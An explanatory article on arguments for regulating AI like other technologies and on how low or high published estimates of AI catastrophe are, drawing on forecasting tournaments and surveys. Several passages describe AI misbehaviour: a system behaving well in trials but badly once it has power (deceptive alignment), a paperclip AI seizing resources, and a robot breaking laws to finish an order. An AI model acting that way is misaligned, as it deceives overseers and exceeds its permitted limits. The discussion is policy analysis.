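# Low AI catastrophe estimates and the case for ordinary technology regulation

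## What is the case for regulating AI like other technologies?

Many writers and policymakers think governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) as they regulate other technologies, through the authorities that already oversee medicine, finance or transport, the courts, and measures that help society absorb shocks. Most of them oppose restricting the most powerful AI systems to a few organizations or halting their development, because they think a catastrophe is unlikely or that nobody can know its probability. The fullest statement of the position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

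The opposing proposals became prominent in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of technology, organised an open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments". According to *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026), fears about AI safety have taken over public debate at least once a year since. In September 2026 the triggers were a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

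### Catastrophe estimates

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that AI causes mass death or human extinction by a given date. The estimate depends on which harm it covers. Mass death includes any event that kills very large numbers of people, including extinction, so a consistent forecaster must give it at least as high a probability as extinction, and may give it a much higher one.

People who follow AI often give their risk estimate as a single number, their "p(doom)", and may not specify the harm or the date. Lina Khan, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, described her view as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor respond that they would use that label only for a p(doom)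 about a thousand times smaller.

A risk estimate also depends on the period it covers. If the risk is the same every year, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe over a century is about 1 in 10,000 a year. A 1 percent chance every year gives about a 63 percent chance over a century, because the probability of avoiding catastrophe for a hundred years is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 percent. A yearly average can also mislead when the risk is uneven. If all of a 1 percent risk falls within one decade, the yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000 during that decade and zero outside it. In this debate, a low estimate ranges from near zero to a few percent by 2100.

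### Ordinary rules and the alternatives

Ordinary regulation means the kinds of rules governments already use for other technologies, such as inspection, standards, liability for damage and incident reporting. American meatpackers in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries competed at the expense of safety, because shoppers could hardly judge how safe the meat was and companies could leave others to bear the cost of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that such races end once regulation makes companies bear that cost themselves, and they expect AI companies to respond in the same way.

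Sector-based regulation assigns each use of AI to the authority for its field. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, supervises medical devices whether or not they contain AI. Selbst and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, point out that regulators spent years applying sector rules to predictive software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits before the release of ChatGPT.

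Resilience means acting before harm occurs so that shocks cause less damage and society recovers. Defences against phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords, are an example. Email providers filter suspicious mail, browsers block malicious sites and employers train their staff. These defences work whether a person or an AI system wrote the message.

Nonproliferation policies, by contrast, limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls on computer chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In the phishing case, a nonproliferation policy would try to stop the thief from getting the model that writes the message, and would also keep it from many honest users. Halting development goes further, since nobody would build the next model during the halt.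 Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish resilience from nonproliferation by where control sits on a range from governments, through model developers and the businesses that deploy AI, to end users. Nonproliferation puts control as close to the government as possible, while resilience usually puts it as close to the user as possible.

Supporters of ordinary regulation call the measures they oppose "drastic" or "extraordinary", but for a long time they left those words vague. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor offered a definition in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They propose that a measure is more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. On this scale,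 voluntary testing of models before release ranks low, and they count the existing US export controls on chips as modest. A licensing regime that gave the government continuing authority over which models companies may release would rank much higher.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe how a technology spreads and who stays in charge of it, and they apply the word even to major technologies such as electricity and the internet. Electric motors and generators did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because the large gains came only when factory owners rebuilt their plants around the production line. They expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons, because somebody has to turn each new model into a product and organisations then have to change how they work. They regard AI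 as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argue that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the causal argument behind this view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that many steps separate a new capability from its effects on society. Companies, institutions and lawmakers have a chance to intervene at each step. The pace of progress in AI laboratories therefore worries Narayanan and Kapoor less than it worries their critics. They take the same view of AI systems that improve their own design, because many of the limits on what such systems can do lie outside the systems.

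*AI as Normal Technology* leaves military AI aside. It describes what its authors consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it, and does not claim that society is ready for the worst cases. In slides with the same title, Narayanan summed up preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

### The argument and its premises

Stated in steps, the case for ordinary regulation runs as follows.

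1. A catastrophe caused by AI is unlikely.
2. Drastic measures against it are costly and may backfire.
3. The kinds of rules that governments already use can handle the risk that remains.
4. Governments should therefore use those rules and leave drastic measures aside.

Much of the support for premise 1 comes from the argument that AI systems must prove reliable in small tasks before organisations trust them with larger decisions, so dangerous systems fail early. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and the owner would switch it off long before anybody trusted it with larger decisions.

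The obvious gap in this reasoning is that a system might behave well in trials and badly once it has power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an important engineering problem, but one that developers can detect by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to help. A reader who doubts that detection will keep up has reason to doubt premise 1.

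The case for ordinary regulation needs a separate argument about deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a 2026 essay that the slow spread of AI through the economy gives no protection against criminals, who don't have to reorganise a factory before doing harm. The risk from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability. The essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, because new capabilities emerge that even the developers did not foresee, and he concludes that governments may have to keep some products off the market.

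Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear weapons to illustrate the burdens in premise 2. Stopping their spread has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and enforcement was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The core techniques are public, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. A government trying to keep a dangerous capability scarce would have to extend its control repeatedly, from open models to paid access and perhaps to the publication of research.

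Such measures may backfire, the argument goes, because they would leave only a few companies building powerful models. A flaw in one model would then affect every product that depends on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s could spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer outside researchers would have the access needed to find the flaw. If somebody stole or leaked the model, a society that had relied on keeping such models scarce would have few other protections.

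The historical evidence for this premise is mixed. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, arguing that encryption would help criminals hide. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. But Narayanan and Kapoor also note that terrorism with dynamite led Americans to accept wider surveillance by the Federal Bureau of Investigation. They object to restriction as the main defence, but grant that holding back advanced AI might help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare.

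Premise 3 draws on the fact that an attacker needs more than AI. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon must still obtain materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can guard each of these, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. But these safeguards depend on governments acting, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that US policy on resilience has been underwhelming. They also report that the US government had not yet acted even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency requirements for AI companies. Premise 3 is therefore about what ordinary rules could achieve under a government willing to fund and enforce them.

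The law professor Paul Ohm reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work in June 2026 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. He endorses most of their view but thinks they rely too heavily on resilience. He would rather confront the small group of investors and companies whose profits from AI give them a reason to resist control.

### Three versions of the case

Some supporters base the case on a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe. In September 2026, President Donald Trump called the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax and refused to allow a slowdown, according to CBS News in *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. Ma (2026), in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, reported that Trump pointed to the existing justice system as the way to deal with bad conduct. The writer Michael Lind makes a more careful version of the argument.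 Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with modifications, are adequate to any threat from AI. He also argues that a single comprehensive law would be a mistake because AI is a tool with separate uses in separate sectors. Some forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at a fraction of a percent, which supports the low estimate, though a forecast does not commit anyone to a policy.

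Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead, in their 2024 essay, that no estimate is good enough to justify drastic policy. They consider the forecasts guesses, because no past event is a close parallel and no theory yields the number, and they say a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of a guess that reasonable people reject. This version of the argument does not need premise 1. It relies on a rule about the burden of proof, which Ohm's review also places on those who say that AI will be unlike every earlier technology. The difference is large because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if a 1 percent risk to billions of lives were well-founded, governments should multiply their spending on the danger and consider stopping AI development.

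A third group argues only that existing regulators are the practical place to start. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026) asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to work through existing agencies with subject expertise, alongside industry-led standards. The R Street Institute, a think tank, welcomed that recommendation in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. Alexander Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, asked in an interview with Farrar (2026), in *Harvard Expert*, why policymakers should treat AI differently from other products. But Pascal also said that catastrophic risk "warrants serious attention" and expressed concern about autonomous AI agents.

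Khan makes the same kind of argument as Pascal even though she once gave a p(doom) of 15 percent, so this version depends little on a low estimate. In a post that Lind quotes, she wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies that release dangerous products, and that new efforts should go ahead alongside the enforcement of old laws. Strong evidence of a high risk would defeat Trump's argument, and a sound method that produced even a 1 percent estimate would defeat the one in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay. Pascal and Khan could accept either result and still want today's agencies to start work, with new rules added later.

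The comparison with other technologies also appeals to people who want tighter control of AI. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of the so-called godfathers of AI argued in the Financial Times in October 2026 that AI is a critical technology, like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Critics of the case for ordinary regulation object that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is far more risk than society allows in nuclear power, aviation and similar industries. They can accept premise 1, that catastrophe is unlikely, and still reject premise 3, because by those industries' standards, rules that left such a large risk in place would not have handled it.

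## How low are the low estimates of AI catastrophe?

Much of the evidence for a low estimate comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran this contest from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and experts on possible causes of catastrophe such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts finished a month before the release of ChatGPT.

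The participants worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their numbers. Forecasters could not be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, so for distant dates the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster guessed what the other participants would answer and the most accurate guessers earned more. The institute also paid bonuses for persuasive arguments, but few people changed their minds. Participants who guessed the others' answers well tended to give lower estimates of extinction, which might reflect better judgment or just better knowledge of how superforecasters think.

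The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The organisers counted any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their 2024 essay that estimates varied enormously within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and a quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or more, and the bottom quarter gave estimates too close to zero to see on the institute's chart. At least a quarter of the AI experts therefore gave lower estimates than the median superforecaster.

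The forecasts for mass death were higher than those for extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, which the tournament defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The AI experts' median was several times that. Many participants thought killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places that an AI system would have little reason to attack. That argument is much weaker when applied to the death of one person in ten. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate covers only extinction, so quoting it as their estimate of "catastrophe" omits about four-fifths of the risk they saw.

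The choice of participants probably affected both medians. About 42 percent of the experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI a leading threat to humanity. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that superforecasters' estimates are biased upward too, since people who worry about extinction have more reason to take up forecasting. If they are right, even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent is too high. However, superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, mostly about politics and economics, and nobody knows whether that skill carries over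 to forecasting a new technology many decades ahead.

The wording of the question may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that the median answer about extinction fell from 5 percent to about 1 in 15 million, almost six orders of magnitude, when it asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events. People who work with probabilities are presumably less affected by wording, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate several hundredfold.

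### What has changed since 2022

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute later checked the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers had become known. It found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

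Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had no significant correlation with how much long-term risk that participant expected. The results therefore don't directly support placing more trust in the experts' higher risk estimates. But the superforecasters' answers suggest that their error about the pace of AI matters to their risk estimates. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2 percent to 1 percent when the institute told them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070.

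The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people with opposing views to find the source of the disagreement, and published the study as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Much of the gap came from differences in wider beliefs about how the world works, which more facts about AI would be unlikely to change.

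*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's newest estimates, which come from a standing panel questioned between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, under two assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and the median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and the median estimates for the same years were 1, 5 and 10 percent.

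These figures are hard to compare with those from 2022, because the panel is different and each estimate depends on an assumed pace of progress. The 2022 AI experts assumed no particular pace, and their median estimate for mass death was closer to the 2026 figure for rapid progress than to the one for slow progress. So there is no clear sign that experts now think AI is more deadly.

Opinion about the size of AI's effects has changed more visibly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared the panel's first and eighth surveys. The share of experts whose most likely forecast was that AI would be the "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent. Superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". Someone who comes to expect rapid progress should raise their estimate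 of the chance of catastrophe, even if they think each kind of AI is no more dangerous than before. The median expert's estimate is low if progress is slow, but it reaches 10 percent, which is no longer low, if progress is rapid.

### Surveys of researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers on the subject produced a higher estimate for a broader harm. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which would include a world in which everyone survives but people have permanently lost control of their future. The median was the same whether the question set no date or asked about the next hundred years,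 but the means were 16.2 and 14.4 percent, respectively, because a minority gave very high answers.

A third version covered only catastrophe from humans' inability to control advanced AI. That is one of several ways AI could cause the same harm, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Yet the median was 10 percent. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that naming a cause makes the harm seem more likely. We can therefore learn little about AI from the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

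Only 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he read the questions and declined because he thought they took the existential threat for granted. If many sceptics did the same, the median is too high. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replied in an *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Among researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5 percent.

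This is good evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the result. It can't show how researchers like Dietterich would have answered. There are probably few of them, though, since only about 15 percent of people who looked at the questions left without answering any.

A self-selected sample can give a very different answer. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the same survey was about 50 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference from the survey partly to the kind of people who attend such an event, and partly to changes in the question and two years of progress in AI.

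### When a catastrophe can be a financial loss

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports the highest figures from a large group of experts. The study, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The 272 participants considered 24 risks from AI, including cyberattacks, false information and unemployment. For each of 18 risks, they estimated at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards. The highest estimate, 21.5 percent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

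Most of the difference between these numbers and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent comes from the definition of catastrophe, rather than from differing opinions of the same danger. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion of financial loss, or did civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm that the experts considered, including property damage, privacy and unequal treatment.

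The financial threshold is easy to reach without anybody dying. One panel member, quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, objected that 200 graphic designers who each lose a year's pay of $50,000 would exceed $1 million of damage. In this study, $1 million was enough for "substantial" harm, two levels below catastrophic. Two million such workers would lose $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe even if the rest of the economy gained. Even a disaster that killed a million people, terrible as it would be, would be about 800 times smaller than one that killed a tenth of humanity.

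The 2026 forecasting panel illustrates how much the threshold for catastrophe matters, because the same experts estimated the risk of both smaller and larger disasters. Their median estimate was 62 percent that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Their median for the death of more than 10 percent of humanity by the same year was 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress. A person can therefore consistently expect a serious AI disaster and still give a low estimate of mass death.

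News reports can easily lose this distinction. Axios opened *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* by saying the experts saw a roughly 20 percent risk of harm "that could kill millions", and gave the full definition only further down. Readers can't work out the panel's estimate for deaths alone from the published percentages, because the experts gave one set of probabilities covering all kinds of harm.

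Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different harms for the same risk, and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. They describe the 10 percent mark as a reference level for comparing risks. Adding up the 18 figures would count some disasters twice, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed biological weapon, for example, could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Each figure is the panel's average, which a few very high answers can raise. Many of the experts work on AI risk or governance, and people choose those jobs partly because they think the risks are serious.

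### Individual estimates

Well-known individuals give estimates from near zero to near certainty. The Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several in September 2026. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, had put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, the entrepreneur Elon Musk at around 20 percent, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at between 10 and 20 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. None of these figures came with a date in the article, and "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

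Low estimates from named people are scarcer, and they often come without a number. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, has said only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) calls predictions of imminent extinction irresponsible and doubts that AI will soon be able to keep improving itself without human help, but he gives no probability either. People who are alarmed have more reason to publish a figure than people who think the danger is negligible, who have little reason to work out whether it is 0.1 or 0.001 percent. A list of famous people's numbers will therefore probably lean high, and its average would be a poor guide to what most informed people think.

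### Converting an estimate to a yearly risk

Safety regulators often set limits on risk per year, while most of these forecasts cover the whole period to 2100. Converting a forecast to a yearly rate requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time, and the simplest is that the rate is constant. If h is this constant yearly rate, or hazard, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is e^(−74h). The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is then p = 1 − e^(−74h), which gives h = −ln(1 − p)/74.

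| Chance by 2100 | Example | Constant yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Superforecasters in 2022, extinction | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| 1% | A round number common in the debate | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| 2% | Experts in 2026, mass death with slow progress | 2.7 in 10,000 |
| 3% | AI experts in 2022, extinction | 4.1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Experts in 2026, mass death with rapid progress | 14 in 10,000 |

The rates in the table are yearly chances that the catastrophe happens. One person's yearly chance of dying in it would be lower if most people survived. The forecasts from 2022 originally covered 78 years, but using that period would lower their rates by only about 5 percent. The period matters far more for the MIT study, where a 10 percent chance within five years is about 210 in 10,000 a year. That is roughly 150 times the rate for a 1 percent chance by 2100, but the study's definition of catastrophe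 includes financial losses.

A constant hazard is a reasonable model for asteroid strikes because the number of asteroids hardly changes from decade to decade, but AI is changing quickly. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarises it, found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. If that is right, the yearly risk of a loss-of-control catastrophe is close to zero now and would rise as AI becomes more capable. Most experts on the forecasting panel expect AGI this century, and their median date is 2050. After that, the risk might fall if people learn to control such systems, or stay high if more dangerous ones keep appearing.

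The forecasts also imply that the risk varies over time. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 0.03 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2050 and 0.38 percent by 2100, which puts more than nine-tenths of the risk after 2050. In 2026 the median expert, assuming rapid progress, expected the danger much sooner. The median forecasts of mass death in that scenario imply a yearly risk of about 25 in 10,000 until 2030, 21 in 10,000 from then until 2050, and 11 in 10,000 for the rest of the century. The constant rate of 14 in 10,000 is little more than half the implied yearly risk before 2030. With slow progress, the yearly risk peaks at about 5 in 10,000 between 2030 and 2050 and is about 2 in 10,000 before and after. These rates are rough because they come from rounded medians.

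## Does the case rest on low estimates or on distrust of all estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject every estimate in a table like that one, including the lowest, and they give no catastrophe estimate themselves. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute offers predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like normal technology. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, replied the same year with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a date for transformative AI either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer such requests by saying that forecasting with detailed scenarios only makes sense to people who already expect superintelligence.

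They do not defend a 1 percent risk as acceptable. Their 2024 essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, then called AI Snake Oil, grants that a well-founded 1 percent estimate would have "drastic" implications. A 1 percent chance that all eight billion people die amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The passage describes what a cost-benefit calculation would recommend, and they distrust such calculations for other reasons too. But anyone who relies on their essay can't dismiss a 1 percent estimate as small and has to argue instead that nobody is in a position to know the probability.

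### Three ways to support a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster cannot justify a probability of extinction from AI to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgment. They think people have stopped asking for evidence for these probabilities because most probabilities people meet come from a sound method, and people assume these do too. If two people announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, listeners would ask for their evidence.

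Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. There is no single correct class, but the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to estimate. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, yet the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock argued that a Greek exit still belonged to wider classes such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

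Some people who are very worried about AI agree with them on this point. One is Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027* and put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent. In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he observes that people have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed humanity, which suggests a base rate near zero. But by his count, about a dozen human-like species have given rise to a more intelligent successor, and the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a base rate near 100 percent. Arguing for one comparison over the other is as hard as answering the original question.

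A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impacts become rarer as size increases, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of calculations that assume a human-level system needs about as much computing power as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than the physics of asteroids. Even if it held, it would help predict when such a system might arrive, but not whether people could control it.

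The remaining basis for estimates is personal judgment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the 75th percentile estimate among AI experts was at least a hundred times the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI system might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, accidentally wiping out humanity. Averaging such guesses removes individual quirks, but not a bias that most forecasters share.

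This is a strong argument against treating 3 percent as a measurement, but a weaker one against rougher conclusions. More than half of the superforecasters, the less worried group, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above one in a thousand. If the true figure were one in a million, most of them would have overestimated it by a factor of more than a thousand. An error that large is possible, since the wording of a question has shifted the public's answers by even more, but a policymaker would want evidence that they made one before treating the whole group's answers as worthless.

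### Can a track record show whom to trust?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't justify trusting a forecaster who gives no reasons for an estimate of AI catastrophe, partly because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings or AI. Their more original argument is that exaggerating rare dangers barely worsens a forecaster's score.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a long list of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know all of them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1 percent, so G overstates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of 10,000. The question is how many predictions each must make before there is a 95 percent chance that F has the better score.

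The answer depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, it is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Let ε be G's floor of 0.01.

1. G's floor matters only for events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the list. On those events, F's average advantage is about ε/4 under the logarithmic score and ε²/3 under the Brier score.
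2. Averaged over the whole list, the advantage is ε times smaller. It comes to about ε²/4, or 0.000025, under the logarithmic score and ε³/3, or 0.0000003, under the Brier score.
3. Luck affects every score. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so luck shifts an average over N predictions by about √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to show, this must be much smaller than the advantage, so N has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

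With ε at 0.01, the two requirements are roughly a hundred million predictions and a trillion. These order-of-magnitude figures leave out constant factors, which raise them to about two billion and two trillion. Nobody will ever make that many predictions, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this kind of exaggeration cannot be detected from a track record.

However, the numbers are so large mainly because F and G predict different events. Most of the luck in their scores comes from the 99 percent of events for which both report the true probability. If F and G answered the same questions, as tournament entrants usually do, their scores on that 99 percent would be identical, the luck would cancel, and roughly a hundred thousand predictions would be enough under either rule. A determined organiser could tell G from F with roughly a thousand by asking only about events with a true probability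 below 1 percent.

Nobody has yet run a test like that on the people who forecast AI catastrophe. The few questions from the 2022 tournament with known answers were not chosen to test tiny probabilities. Even a thousand questions about floods, coups and bank failures would not show whether the same people can judge AI. The practical conclusion of the 2024 essay holds because existing track records can't show whether a forecaster who says 1 percent is more accurate than one who says one in a million.

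The scoring rules penalize underestimates much more harshly. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that unsure forecasters will report the high end of their range, although they add in a footnote that the rules reward reporting the mean of the range. They suggest that the median might be closer to what people ordinarily mean by a belief.

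The choice between mean and median matters for a government. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the true risk is zero and a 40 percent chance that it is 5 percent. The median is zero and the mean is 2 percent. Out of a hundred technologies that fit this description, forty would carry a 5 percent risk and about two would end in catastrophe, as the mean implies. A government that relied on the median would expect no catastrophes. A forecaster who reports the mean therefore isn't exaggerating, even if it looks high compared with the most likely value.

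### Speculative risk and asteroid 2024 YR4

The example of a risk that may be zero is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call a speculative risk in their 2025 essay. They use the term when people don't know whether the true risk is zero, and further observation or research could settle the question. They illustrate it with the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path already determined whether it would hit, and the 2 percent reflected only the limits of the measurements. Further measurements showed that it would miss.

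They contrast this with a forecast that the chance of nuclear war in the next decade is 10 percent, which mostly reflects how unpredictable events are. Better observation will not reduce that number to zero. They treat catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, as similar to the asteroid case. The danger depends on assumptions about how such systems will work, and research could show that those assumptions are false. They consider it by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss.

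The AI Futures Project disputes the distinction between forecasting an AI catastrophe and forecasting a nuclear war. It argues that nuclear war will also either happen or not, so someone with complete foreknowledge would put its chance at 0 or 100 percent. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Unknown facts could be decisive in both cases, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will pursue goals of their own. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but calls this a difference of degree.

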